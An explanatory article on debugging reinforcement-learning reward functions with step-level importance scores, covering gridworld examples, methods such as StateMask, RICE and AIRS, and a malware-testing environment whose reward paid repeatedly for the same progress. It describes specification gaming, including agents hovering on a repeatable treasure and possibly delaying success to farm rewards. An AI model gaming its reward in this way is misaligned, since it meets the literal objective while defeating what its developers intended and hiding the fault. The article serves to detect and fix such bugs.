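# Debugging reward functions with explanations: how an agent's importance scores can locate specification bugs

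## What does it mean to debug a reward function through an explanation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. People often write it by hand, and like other code, it can contain bugs.

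To look for those bugs, a developer can apply an explanation method to a recorded run of a trained agent. The method gives each step an importance score, a number for how much that step mattered to the outcome. The developer then compares the scores with the rewards at the same steps and with what anyone who understands the task would expect. If they clash, the reward function may be at fault.

### A gridworld

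Researchers often test ideas on gridworlds, toy problems in which an agent moves around a board. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-by-six gridworld with large treasures worth 10, small treasures worth 1 and pits worth -5. Suppose the agent starts in the bottom left corner. The only large treasure is in the top right corner, ten moves away, and the only small one is two moves along the route there. A treasure disappears once the agent collects it.

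At each step the agent is in some state, which here consists of its own square and the treasures still on the board. It then takes an action, either moving one square up, down, left or right or staying put. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In a toy problem like this, we could write the policy out as a table. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell why it chose an action by reading its weights. An episode is one complete run, which here ends when the agent reaches the large treasure or after 50 steps.

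The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The direct route earns 1 at step 2 and 10 at step 10. Without discounting (γ = 1) that makes a return of 11. With γ = 0.99 it makes 0.99 + 9.14, or about 10.1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, "expected" because chance may affect both the agent's choices and their results.

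### The reward function as a specification

This procedure uses only the reward function, not the designer's intentions, to define what the agent should achieve. The reward function therefore serves as a specification, like those in ordinary engineering, and a designer can get it wrong in familiar ways.

The designer can leave out a penalty. Suppose every move drains a battery, but the reward function doesn't penalise moving. Without discounting, a wandering 40-step route to the large treasure returns 11, the same as the direct route. A discount factor of 0.99 lowers the wandering route's return to about 7.7, but discounting is a poor substitute for the missing penalty because it penalises standing still as heavily as moving.

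A reward that the agent can collect repeatedly does more damage. If the programmer forgets to take the small treasure off the board, the agent can keep stepping off the treasure's square and back on, earning 1 every second step. Over 50 steps it earns 25, more than twice the reward for the intended route.

The rewards and penalties can also be out of proportion. Suppose the designer has now added a penalty of 0.2 per move but has cut the large treasure to 1.5, as Rachum and colleagues plan to do in one of their deliberately broken grids. An agent that has just picked up the small treasure needs eight more moves to reach the large one. It would lose 1.6 in penalties to gain 1.5, so it does better to stay where it is.

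All three problems have occurred in real software. *AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network-attack simulator had no penalty for time and gave a reward that could be collected repeatedly. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a malware-testing environment gave rewards so close to zero that learning was difficult.

An agent that exploits such a gap is gaming its specification. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded according to how little clutter is visible, so it could hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. The paper presents 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, including a group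 about real systems that gamed their training signals.

A reward bug is an unintended feature of the reward function that misdirects or hinders learning. It need not lead to gaming, which is a behaviour of the agent. For example, rewards close to zero may leave the agent with too little to learn from.

Reward bugs are hard to catch because they don't crash the program. As the agent learns to hover around the small treasure, its return climbs past 11 towards 25, and a developer who watches only the return will conclude that nothing is wrong.

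### Where else the fault can sit

Suppose a developer finds that the agent stays on the small treasure's square. A reward of only 1.5 for the large treasure would explain this, but so would several mistakes outside the reward function.

The fault can lie in the learning process. Rachum and colleagues plan to inject several faults, including a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. For an agent at the small treasure, a reward of 10 on the eighth move is then worth only 10 × 0.3⁷, about 0.002, while the first move alone carries a penalty of 0.2. The agent stays put, although the reward function is correct. Reward clipping, also on their list, has the same effect. Many training programs cap the size of rewards, commonly at 1, to keep learning stable, and under that cap the large treasure is worth no more than the small one.

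The environment code, which takes the agent's actions and computes the next state, can also be wrong. A mistake in the movement rules might make the top right corner unreachable. The agent's observations might also be false. For example, Rachum and colleagues plan to make a temperature sensor in a simulated data centre read 5°C too high. Dharna and colleagues also distinguish agents that gamed a training signal from agents that broke constraints their developers thought the environment enforced.

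The reward function often sits in the same file as the rest of the environment, so what separates them is what the code does. The distinction matters for the repair. A developer who mistook the 0.3 discount for a reward fault could get the agent walking again by raising the large treasure above about 1,300, but this would leave the discount wrong and make the reward wrong too. An agent may also fail when there is no bug, as when it learns to cool a data centre in summer weather and then has to do it in winter.

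### Explaining an action and explaining an outcome

An explanation of an agent describes, in terms a person can use, why it acts as it does or why a run turned out as it did. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts the methods by what they explain: the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a single action.

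Much of the earlier research focused on single actions. It borrowed techniques from image classifier research to find which part of the agent's observation led to its choice. If the agent turns upwards beside a pit, for example, this kind of feature-level explanation might highlight the pit.

A step-level explanation covers a whole episode and picks out the steps that decided its result. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with Pong. While the ball is travelling towards the opponent, the agent can move its paddle at random for a few steps and probably lose nothing. A random move just as the ball arrives will probably make the agent miss, so that step matters much more to the final score. Methods differ in how they measure this importance. StateMask trains a second network, the mask network, to find the steps at which random actions leave the return unchanged.

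Yu and colleagues compare the two kinds of explanation for an agent that alters malware, one change at a time, until a detector misses it. The agent observes the program's call graph, a map of which functions call which. A feature-level method identifies the part of the graph that led the agent to make a particular change, while a step-level method identifies the changes that got the malware past the detector.

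Step-level explanations are attractive for finding reward bugs because some bugs show up only across a whole episode. When the agent hovers around the small treasure, a feature-level explanation would presumably highlight the treasure each time the agent stepped back onto the square. That would look correct, since the agent is supposed to collect treasure. The problem is that it collects the same treasure 25 times in one episode. Feature-level explanations can still be useful, for instance when an agent reacts to something that should be irrelevant to it, but they don't help much in working out why an episode received the reward it did.

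### Two kinds of mismatch

A step-level explanation puts a second column of numbers next to the rewards. A developer can use it in two ways.

The first is to compare the columns. A **score–reward mismatch** occurs when steps receive similar rewards but very different importance scores, or the reverse. In the grid without a penalty for moving, suppose the programmer meant to give a reward of 1 for picking up the small treasure, but the code checks whether the agent has the treasure instead of whether the agent has just picked it up. Every step from the second onwards then gives a reward of 1. An agent that picks up the treasure and then stands still collects 49 by the end of the episode, whereas one that walks straight on to the large treasure ends the episode at step 10 with 19.

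A developer can test the agent that stands still by replacing its actions with random ones, one step at a time. A random action at step 1 or 2 will usually delay the pickup and lose the agent one or two rewards. From step 3 onwards, it changes nothing as long as there is no pit nearby. Steps 2 and 3 earn the same reward, but only the action at step 2 affects the return, so the developer has good reason to ask why step 3 is rewarded. In their work on RICE, Cheng and colleagues examined the reward design of the malware-testing environment because they found this kind of mismatch between similar rewards and very different importance scores.

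The developer can also compare the scores with what they believe about the task. A **score–expectation mismatch** is a high or low importance score on a step where the developer expected the opposite. In the hovering episode, the developer assumes that the small treasure no longer matters after step 2. If later visits to it score as high as the first, that assumption is wrong. Yu and colleagues write that an explanation that contradicts human understanding may indicate a bug in the application's design. They found the faults in the network simulator by investigating a score that seemed counterintuitive.

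A script could flag candidates using the comparison with rewards, since this requires only the record of the run. Someone who knows what the task is for has to make the comparison with expectations, and that person may be mistaken about the best way to do it.

Either mismatch is a reason to inspect the reward function, but not proof that it contains a bug. On the correct grid, for example, the agent's route may pass beside a pit. A step past the pit and a step across open ground both earn 0, but a random action beside the pit can lose the agent 5, while on open ground it only wastes a little time. The importance scores therefore differ sharply even though the rewards are equal and the reward function is correct. A reward applies to a single step, whereas an importance score reflects everything that follows from that step, so the two will often differ in tasks with delayed consequences. The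 scores may also be inaccurate, and a bad discount factor or a broken sensor can produce surprising scores even when the reward function is correct.

Importance scores also can't be used to determine what the designer wanted, because they measure effects on the return, which is computed from the reward function under suspicion. If that function rewards hovering, an accurate method will score the hovering steps as important. Knowledge of the designer's intent has to come from the developer or the task documentation.

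### How the idea developed

The search for reward bugs grew out of work with other aims. Older methods picked out important states using the agent's value function, which estimates future return. Yu and colleagues object that this is an estimate of expected return, so it fits the result of an individual episode poorly. In the 2021 paper *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues presented what they believed was the first method to explain a policy by identifying the time steps most critical to the final reward in each episode. They used it to understand agents, attack them and patch their policies, but took the reward function as given.

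In 2023, AIRS extended step-level explanation to security applications and to detecting bad reward designs. StateMask introduced the mask network later that year. In 2024, RICE simplified the training of that network, mainly to improve agents whose learning had stalled, and it covers the reward flaws in a case study in its appendix. Xinyu Xing is an author of all four papers, so closely connected teams found the reward bugs that AIRS and RICE report.

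None of these papers tested whether a developer with an explanation repairs a broken agent better than a developer without one. In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed a benchmark that would judge explanation methods this way, with an AI coding agent in place of the developer. So far they have published its design but no results.

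## How is an importance score computed?

The most direct way to measure how much a step mattered is to change it and see how the return changes. A program replays the recorded episode up to that step, replaces the agent's action with a random one, lets the policy finish the episode and records the difference in return. It repeats this with other random actions, averages the differences and moves on to the next step. Most of the methods researchers use are designed to get a similar answer with less computation.

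### Changing one action at a time

Suppose the agent in the six-by-six gridworld starts at (3, 4), counting columns and rows from the bottom left. The large treasure, which gives a reward of 10, is at (6, 6), and there is a pit at (5, 5). Every step subtracts 0.2 from the return, whether or not the agent moves, and there is no discounting. The agent goes right three times and up twice, so its return is 10 − 5 × 0.2 = 9.

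At step 3 the agent stands just below the pit and moves right. It had four other options. Going up would have taken it through the pit, at a cost of 5. Going down or left would have added two steps to the journey, at a cost of 0.4, and standing still would have added one, at a cost of 0.2. The average loss is (5 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 4 = 1.5, and that is the importance score of step 3. The same sum for every step gives:

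| Step | Square and action | Reward | Loss from each other action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4), right | −0.2 | up 0, down 0.4, left 0.4, stay 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (4, 4), right | −0.2 | up 0, down 0.4, left 0.4, stay 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (5, 4), right | −0.2 | up 5, down 0.4, left 0.4, stay 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | (6, 4), up | −0.2 | right 0.2, down 0.4, left 0.4, stay 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | (6, 5), up | 9.8 | left 5.4, down 0.4, right 0.2, stay 0.2 | 1.55 |

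Steps 1 and 3 earn the same reward, but step 3 scores six times as high because of the pit. Step 5 earns 9.8, more than the return of the whole episode, yet its score is barely higher than step 3's. Averaging also matters because a single random action at step 3 would show a loss of 0.4 or less three times out of four, making the step look unimportant.

Brute force of this kind is slow and needs a simulator that can return to any chosen point in an episode. Yu and colleagues timed it on 500 episodes in each of several tasks. For a driving task with episodes of about 1,000 steps, it took 512,176 seconds (nearly six days), while their own method, AIRS, took 791 seconds including training. They rejected brute force because they wanted explanations in close to real time, but a developer investigating a single run can wait longer. Their figures imply about 17 minutes for one driving episode and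 about two seconds for a 15-step episode of selfish mining, a way of cheating at cryptocurrency mining. Averaging over more random actions would multiply these times, but brute force is still practical for short episodes.

### Training a network to find the unimportant steps

StateMask, a method by Cheng and colleagues, trains one mask network to score every state the agent might reach. The network takes the current state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent takes its own action. If it outputs 1, a random different action replaces the agent's. Because the agent's policy stays fixed, it can be treated as part of the environment, and learning when to mask becomes a separate reinforcement-learning problem. After training, a state's importance score is the probability that the network outputs 0 there.

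The aim of the training is to minimise

|η(original) − η(masked)|

where η is the expected return, first of the agent acting alone and then of the agent with the mask applied. The absolute value means that a masked agent mustn't do better than the original either. If it did, the mask would be randomising steps at which the agent makes mistakes, and those steps matter to the result as much as the agent's good moves do.

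A network that always outputs 0 never masks, so it would reduce the difference to zero without explaining anything. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a sparsity constraint, which requires the network to mask at least a fraction c of the time on average. If c were 0.4 in the five-step episode, the network would have to mask about two steps, and masking the first two would do the least damage. In the version they ran, they replaced the constraint with a bonus for masking, weighted by w. They set w to zero in five of their ten games, so the objective in those games did not rule out a network that never masks. When they varied w in two games, the accuracy of the explanations changed little.

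The absolute value makes the objective awkward to optimise. The obvious approach is to push the masked return up whenever it is below the original and down whenever it is above. Suppose the original return is 9 and the masked return is 8.9. An upward push might overshoot to 9.3, the next push might bring it down to 8.6, and the process might never settle. Cheng and colleagues prevent this with a condition on each update. When the masked return is below the original, the gap can't grow as long as

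η(old mask) ≤ η(new mask) ≤ 2η(original) − η(old mask).

In the example, the new masked return must lie between 8.9 and 9.1. The previous masked return was 8.9, and 9.1 is equally far above 9, so even an overshoot can't leave the masked return further from 9 than it was before.

The goal of training is therefore to raise the masked return without exceeding the upper limit. A standard approach is a primal-dual method, which adds a penalty for exceeding the limit, weighted by λ. The program alternates between updating the mask network with λ fixed and updating λ with the network fixed. λ starts at zero and rises if the estimated masked return exceeds the limit. Once λ passes 1, the network's updates lower the return instead of raising it. The estimate comes from episodes played with the old mask, so it is reliable only if the new mask is similar. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep each update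 small by using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm.

Even so, the masked return differed from the original by 5.17% on average across the ten games, and by 14.98% in the worst case, a card game called DouDizhu. StateMask only needs to get actions from the policy and run the environment, so it doesn't require the agent's weights or value function. Training took 800 environment steps for balancing a pole on a cart, but 80 million for the strategy game StarCraft II.

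Unlike the brute-force score, this score is a probability rather than an amount of return, so a score of 0.9 doesn't indicate three times the loss of a score of 0.3. And because the network's only input is the current state, it gives that state the same score whether the agent went on to win or lose the episode.

### A simpler objective, if random actions never help

RICE, by Cheng and colleagues, drops most of this machinery by assuming that acting at random for one step never helps the agent on average. Formally, it assumes that the average advantage of a random action is zero or negative in every state. The advantage of an action, A(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, minus the expected return from following the policy all along.

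It follows that the masked agent can't do better than the original. The proof uses a known result, the performance difference lemma, which says that the difference in return between two policies is proportional to the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the old policy, taken across the states that the new policy visits. Suppose that in state s the mask keeps the agent's action with probability ξ(s). The average advantage of what the masked agent does there is

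ξ(s) × 0 + (1 − ξ(s)) × (average advantage of a random action).

The first term is zero because a policy has no advantage over itself. The second can't be positive, by assumption. Since this holds in every state, η(masked) ≤ η(original).

The absolute value is now unnecessary, because minimising the gap is the same as maximising the masked return. Ordinary PPO can do that without a limit or a price λ. To stop the network from never masking, RICE adds a bonus α to the reward for each masked step:

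R′ = R + α × (1 if masked, 0 if not).

Across eight tasks, this change cut the time to train the mask network by 16.8% on average, mainly because it removes StateMask's need to keep estimating the returns that λ depends on. Training the mask network for a driving agent took about 25 hours instead of 30.

The bonus can be too small to separate important steps from unimportant ones, as in the five-step episode. Cheng and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0001 to 0.01. Masking any of the five steps loses at least 0.25 on average, far more than such a bonus would earn, so the best mask keeps every action. All five steps would then tie for the highest score, although their brute-force scores differ by up to a factor of six. In general, the exact solution to RICE's objective can give each step either the highest or the lowest score, and intermediate scores come from a network that hasn't fully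 reached that solution. The original constraint, which sets a minimum fraction of masked steps, would at least force a choice between steps. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues argue that the mask approximates the difference between the value of the agent's action and the average value of all actions. That would justify using the scores to rank steps, but they don't derive the approximation from the objective.

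The assumption is least likely to hold for a poorly trained agent. In the StateMask paper, Cheng and colleagues had already tested almost the same objective on weak agents in four games. In the board game Breakthrough, the masked return was off by 28.57%, compared with 12.89% for StateMask, and the explanations were less accurate. They attribute this to the agent's blunders. A random action often does better than a blunder, so a network that maximises return masks that step and so marks it as unimportant. RICE, which is meant for agents whose learning has stalled, nevertheless reports explanations about as accurate as StateMask's on its eight tasks.

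Whether the assumption holds depends on the reward function as written. It readily holds for an agent that has learned to exploit a loophole well, since a random action would interrupt the exploit. It may not hold for an agent that has learned almost nothing, for instance because its rewards are close to zero.

### Predicting the final reward

EDGE and AIRS compute importance scores from finished episodes, without changing any actions. They fit a model that predicts each episode's final reward from its steps, then derive the scores from the model's weights.

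EDGE, a method by Guo and colleagues, first passes the states and actions through a recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order and carries information forward. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats similar inputs as having related outputs, then captures how steps and whole episodes resemble each other. Finally, a linear regression has one weight for each time step, and these weights are the importance scores. In the basic version the weights are constants, so step 30 gets the same score in every episode. Such scores may reveal a general pattern, but they are little help in finding what went wrong in a single episode. Guo and colleagues also describe a variant in which a small network produces separate weights for each episode.

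Yu and colleagues designed AIRS to explain individual episodes. A recurrent network turns each state into a summary x that includes what came before it. Two further networks then process each summary: g reduces it to a single number and θ gives that number a weight. The predicted final reward is

r = θ(x₁)g(x₁) + θ(x₂)g(x₂) + … + θ(x_T)g(x_T) + b

where T is the last step and b is a constant. Training adjusts all three networks to reduce the squared error of the prediction, with an extra term that encourages similar episodes to have similar weights. The score of step t is the size of its weight, |θ(x_t)|.

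The amount a step adds to the predicted reward is its weight multiplied by g, which is different from its AIRS score. If one step has a weight of 2 and a g of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.5 and a g of 4, the first scores four times as high but adds only 0.2 to the predicted reward, while the second adds 2. A developer who finds a surprising AIRS score should also check the product of the weight and g.

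AIRS also scores only half of each episode. It keeps the continuous stretch of steps whose states correlate best with the final reward across all episodes, and gives every other step a score of zero. A step may therefore score zero only because it fell outside this stretch.

The more basic limitation is that a good predictor of an outcome needn't be a cause of it. Just after a driving agent has crashed, the state of the car strongly predicts a low final reward, but no action at that point could prevent the crash. A prediction model is therefore likely to give that step a large weight, while brute force would give it a score near zero. But AIRS is fast. Once trained, it explained 500 episodes in 18 to 26 seconds, depending on the task.

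### Scores from the value function

Many agents learn a value function during training, and value-based scores are computed directly from its estimates of future return. The simplest, which Cheng and colleagues call Value-max, is the estimated return from each state. In the five-step episode, the correct values are 9, 9.2, 9.4, 9.6 and 9.8, so Value-max would rank the steps by how close the agent is to the treasure, regardless of the pit.

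A better score is the gap between the value of the best action and the average value of all the actions. With correct values and equal weight on all five actions, the gaps are 0.2, 0.2, 1.2, 0.24 and 1.24. These are four-fifths of the brute-force scores, because this average includes the best action, which loses nothing. The two methods therefore give the same ranking for an agent that plays and estimates perfectly.

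Real value functions contain errors. Cheng and colleagues point out that these functions tend to give similar values to consecutive states, which makes it hard to single out one step. Some developers release an agent without its value function. Others never trained one that covers individual actions, so someone has to estimate it afterwards, which removes the speed advantage.

### Borrowing from software debugging

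Spectrum-based fault localisation is a long-standing statistical technique for locating bugs in programs. It runs a program on many tests and ranks each line of code by how much more often the line runs in failing tests than in passing ones. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues apply this idea to an agent's decisions.

Pouget and colleagues' program runs the agent many times. Whenever the agent enters a new state, the program randomly picks either the policy's action or a simple default, such as repeating the previous action, and keeps that choice whenever the state recurs in the run. It then marks the run as a pass or a fail. For each state, it counts the passes and fails separately for the policy's action and the default. Suppose the policy acted in a state in 60 runs, of which 54 passed, and the default replaced it in 40 runs, of which 10 passed. The success rate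 was 90% with the policy and 25% with the default, so the decision in that state clearly matters. If 36 of the 40 default runs had passed, both rates would have been 90%, and the state would rank low. The researchers use four standard formulas to turn such counts into rankings.

The rankings were tested with pruned agents, which follow the policy only in the highest-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. In Pong, a pruned agent that kept the policy in 21% of states recovered 90% of the original performance, whereas a random ranking needed 79%. The results were weaker in harder games. In 6 of 23 Atari games, the pruned agents never reached 90% of the original performance. In Space Invaders, the pruned agent needed the policy in only 30% of states, but it spent 93% of its steps in those states, so its behaviour was hardly simpler.

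The developer decides what counts as a pass, which may be this method's most useful feature for finding reward bugs. Most of the experiments use a minimum reward as the condition, but Pouget and colleagues also mention reaching a destination, which doesn't depend on the suspect reward function. A developer could rank the states once by reward and once by task completion, then look closely at any state near the top of one list and the bottom of the other. Pouget and colleagues didn't try this, and it works only if the developer can write a reliable test of success.

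### Steps that work together

Changing one action at a time can miss important steps when two steps do the same job. Suppose the agent presses a switch at step 2 and again at step 4, and either press opens a door to a treasure worth 10. Replacing either press alone doesn't change the reward, because the other press still opens the door. Both steps therefore get a score of zero, although the agent would miss the treasure if both were replaced.

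The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together, deals with this. To compute it, we imagine the members of a group joining one at a time, record how much each adds on arrival, and average those amounts over every possible order. With the two presses, whichever comes first adds 10 and the other adds nothing. Each press therefore averages 5 over the two orders, and the scores add up to the full 10.

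Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply this to agents. Their justification rests on four requirements, which only the Shapley value satisfies:

- The scores add up to the whole difference between having every member and having none.
- Members that always make the same difference get the same score.
- A member that never makes a difference gets zero.
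- If two games are combined into a weighted sum, so are the scores.

None of the other methods described here comes with a comparable argument for why its numbers are the right ones.

Beechey and colleagues divide credit among the features of a state, such as a vehicle's speed, rather than among the steps of an episode, so their method doesn't directly replace StateMask or AIRS. The switch example applies the same idea to steps, but an exact calculation then needs the expected return for every combination of kept and replaced actions. There are 32 combinations for five steps and more than a billion for 30, so in practice a program would have to sample them.

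Beechey and colleagues' framework also separates explanations of an agent's behaviour, of the outcomes of that behaviour, and of predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work with Shapley values often confused these and never explained outcomes. The same distinction applies to step-level scores, where brute force measures an effect on the outcome and a value-based score describes the agent's prediction of it. If a value-based score looks odd, the mistake may therefore be in the value function rather than the reward.

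### Testing whether the scores are right

There is usually no answer key for importance scores, so researchers test them by intervening. The fidelity test that most of this work uses comes from Guo and colleagues, and StateMask and RICE adopt it with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. An explanation method first picks out a stretch of l important steps in an episode of L steps. The program replays the episode to the start of that stretch, makes the agent act at random until the end of it, and then lets the policy finish. If d is the size of the resulting change in reward and d_max is the largest change possible, the fidelity score is

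log(d/d_max) − log(l/L).

Suppose a method selects 10 steps out of 100, and randomising them causes half of the largest possible change. With natural logarithms, the score is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6. A method that needs 20 steps for the same effect scores about 0.9. The score subtracts the second term because randomising more steps usually causes a larger change, whichever steps they are.

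Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE, Value-max and the value gap in ten games, using 500 episodes of each game. StateMask had the highest fidelity in every game, whether they took the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of steps. Its lead over EDGE was especially large in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, and they attributed this to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes.

In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues made agents act at random during the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest, and measured how far the agents' winning rates fell. In Pong, the rate fell by 84.9 percentage points with StateMask's choice of steps, 63.0 with EDGE's, 36.2 with the value gap's and 0.4 with Value-max's. The results for StateMask and EDGE were much closer in Connect 4, at 35.4 and 33.3 points. In a simulated penalty shoot-out, the results for StateMask and the value gap were nearly the same.

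These results are good evidence that StateMask finds steps where random actions do damage. But StateMask trains by trying random actions, so the test measures exactly what the method was trained to do, which isn't true of EDGE or the value-based scores. The test also covers only high-scoring steps, and because it uses the longest unbroken run of them, it may leave out an isolated step with the highest score of all. Someone comparing scores with rewards needs to trust the low scores too. For StateMask, the evidence on those is the average change of 5.17% in return when the mask randomises the steps it scores as unimportant.

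Yu and colleagues used a different measure for AIRS. They randomised the agent's actions at the step or steps AIRS ranked highest, then divided the change in reward by the change from randomising actions at steps chosen by chance. A score of 1 is therefore no better than guessing. AIRS beat the alternatives in every task, but it scored only 1.07 in one of the two versions of the network-attack simulator. When they randomised 30% of an episode in the driving task, every method scored below 1. They suggest that random actions over such a long stretch ruin the episode wherever they occur, and recommend focusing on single steps or short sequences.

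Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people to evaluate StateMask's explanations. Of these participants, 29% were experts in explaining reinforcement learning or had published on it, and 20% had never heard of the field. They watched videos of the penalty shoot-out that highlighted the steps each method had identified as critical, then chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. In total, 71% chose StateMask's explanation when the agent was nearly optimal, and 59% did when it was weaker.

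This study measured preferences, and nobody had to find a fault in an agent or a reward function. Agreement with intuition is also a questionable standard for debugging, because a developer is looking for scores that conflict with intuition. An explanation method that always highlighted what people expected would do well in such a study but would never reveal a bug.

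## How did importance scores expose a faulty reward in a malware-testing environment?

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues used RICE to explain an agent that alters malware until a detector misses it. Security researchers build such agents to find a detector's weaknesses before attackers do. In one run, the agent took the same action several times in a row and earned a similar reward each time, but the mask network gave a high importance score only to the first. The repeats had almost no effect on the outcome, so it was odd that they earned about as much as the first.

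Cheng and colleagues had also noticed that further training improved the agent surprisingly little. Continuing with PPO raised its evasion rate, the share of runs in which it got the file past the detector, from 42.2% to 49.3%, while RICE raised it to 57.5%. They expected RICE to do better because it starts some training episodes from the steps with the highest importance scores and gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. But the gap was larger than they expected, and they wondered whether the reward was discouraging the agent from finding good solutions.

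Slow progress is weak evidence of a reward bug, because training stalls for many reasons. The gap between the two methods was also only about 8 percentage points, and the standard deviation of each result was nearly 9. The mismatch between rewards and importance scores was more useful because it occurred at particular steps, where a developer could look up what the reward function had computed.

### The original reward

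The detector gives each version of the file a score, which is higher the more the file looks like malware. Call the original file's score sc₀ and the score after step t sc_t. If sc_t is below a fixed threshold, the file has evaded the detector, the agent earns 10 and the episode ends. Otherwise the agent earns

sc₀ − sc_t

and carries on, for up to ten steps.

Cheng and colleagues were dealing with a real bug in an environment that other people had written. The original version, by Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), gave the agent a reward of 10 for evading the detector and nothing otherwise. Bobby Filar, who worked on the original, later extended it in a public project called *Malware Bypass Research using Reinforcement Learning*, which Cheng and colleagues used. Adding a reward for partial progress is sensible, since an agent that has never succeeded would otherwise have nothing to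 learn from.

The reward is faulty because it compares each version of the file with the original instead of with the previous version. Cheng and colleagues don't give the detection scores from their run, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose the original file scores 0.95. The agent's first action lowers the score to 0.70, and repeating it leaves the score at 0.70. The table compares the original reward with a reward for the change at each step, sc_{t−1} − sc_t, and with three times that amount.

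| Step | Detection score | sc₀ − sc_t | sc_{t−1} − sc_t | 3 × (sc_{t−1} − sc_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Each of 2 to 10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Under the original rule, the agent makes progress once and collects the reward for it ten times. We can see why by splitting the reward in two:

sc₀ − sc_t = (sc₀ − sc_{t−1}) + (sc_{t−1} − sc_t).

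The first bracket is the progress the agent had made before step t, and the second is what step t added. From step 2 onwards, the second bracket is zero, so the whole 0.25 comes from the first.

This accounts for the odd importance scores. Before the score has dropped, a random action may reduce the agent's reward by 0.25 or more. Once it has dropped, the agent receives the 0.25 at every step whatever it does, as long as no action raises the score again. Randomising the repeats therefore doesn't reduce the reward, and the mask network rates them as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues ask why the agent "assigns" similar rewards to these steps, but the environment sets the rewards, so its code is where to look for the answer.

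### What the repeated reward encourages

In an episode of T steps, a drop at step k earns its reward T − k + 1 times, unless the agent succeeds first. An early drop is therefore worth far more than a late one. With T = 10, a drop of 0.25 at step 1 earns 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. A drop of 0.40 at step 8 earns only 3 × 0.40 = 1.2, although it brings the file closer to evading the detector.

This can lead the agent to choose a plan that never succeeds over one that might. Suppose one plan reliably lowers the score by 0.25 at step 1 but then makes no further progress, while another leaves the score unchanged until step 10, when it has some chance p of evading the detector. Without discounting, the first plan earns 2.5 and the second earns 10p on average, so the second earns more only if p is above 25%. If the agent earned sc_{t−1} − sc_t instead, the first plan would earn 0.25, and the second would earn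 more whenever p was above 2.5%.

The original reward can also make it profitable to delay success. Suppose the agent has already lowered the score by 0.25 and knows an action that will evade the detector. If it takes that action now, it earns 10. If it wastes a step first, it earns 0.25 now and 10 a step later, which is worth 0.25 + 10γ. Waiting is better when

0.25 + 10γ > 10, or γ > 0.975.

A typical discount factor is above this threshold. For example, the PPO tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets γ to 0.99. At that value, waiting one step earns 10.15 instead of 10, and waiting eight steps earns about 11.2. A larger drop lowers the threshold. A drop of 0.40, for instance, lowers it to 0.96.

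The agent in the puzzling run was repeating an action that no longer did anything, which is the easiest way to waste a step. But an agent that had not learned a way to succeed might do the same, since it would earn 0.25 per step anyway. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether that run ended in success.

The same appendix reports action counts from a separate experiment, in which Cheng and colleagues ran an agent trained with the original reward 500 times. It succeeded in 169 runs (33.8%). Across all 500, it took at least 4,919 actions out of a possible 5,000, or 10 per run. The 331 failures can account for at most 3,310 of these, so the 169 successes took at least 1,609, or about 9.5 each. When this agent succeeded, it usually did so on the last or second-to-last action allowed.

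An agent that had learned to delay would behave this way, but 4,914 of this agent's actions were the same one, so it may have found one slow method and stuck to it. After refinement with RICE, still under the original reward, the agent succeeded more often and took far fewer steps, which also counts against deliberate delay. The listed actions imply about 3.4 steps per success, but the counts may be incomplete. Another agent in the same table has too few listed actions to cover even its failed runs, if each of those lasted ten steps.

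If the repeated reward was causing delay, agents trained without it should succeed earlier on the same files. Cheng and colleagues report only how often their repaired agent succeeded, so it would be useful to compare when agents succeed under the two rewards.

### Two diagnoses and a third

Cheng and colleagues identified two problems with the reward function. One was that the reward is non-Markovian. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In this environment the state describes the current version of the file, but the reward also depends on the original file's score. Two runs could reach identical files from different originals, take the same action and receive different rewards. The agent can't observe what caused the difference, which makes the action's value harder to learn.

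The other problem was that many rewards before success were close to zero, which Cheng and colleagues think makes it easy for agents to get stuck.

They connect the first problem to the puzzling run, saying that a reward based on the original file may give the same amount for the same action in consecutive steps. That is right for this rule, but an agent can be rewarded repeatedly for the same progress without the reward being non-Markovian, and vice versa. If the programmer added the original score, sc₀, to the state, the reward would be Markovian, since the agent's current and next states would contain everything needed to compute it. The agent would still receive 0.25 ten times for one drop. A reward of 1 − sc_t would also reward the same progress repeatedly, and it would be Markovian without any change to the state.

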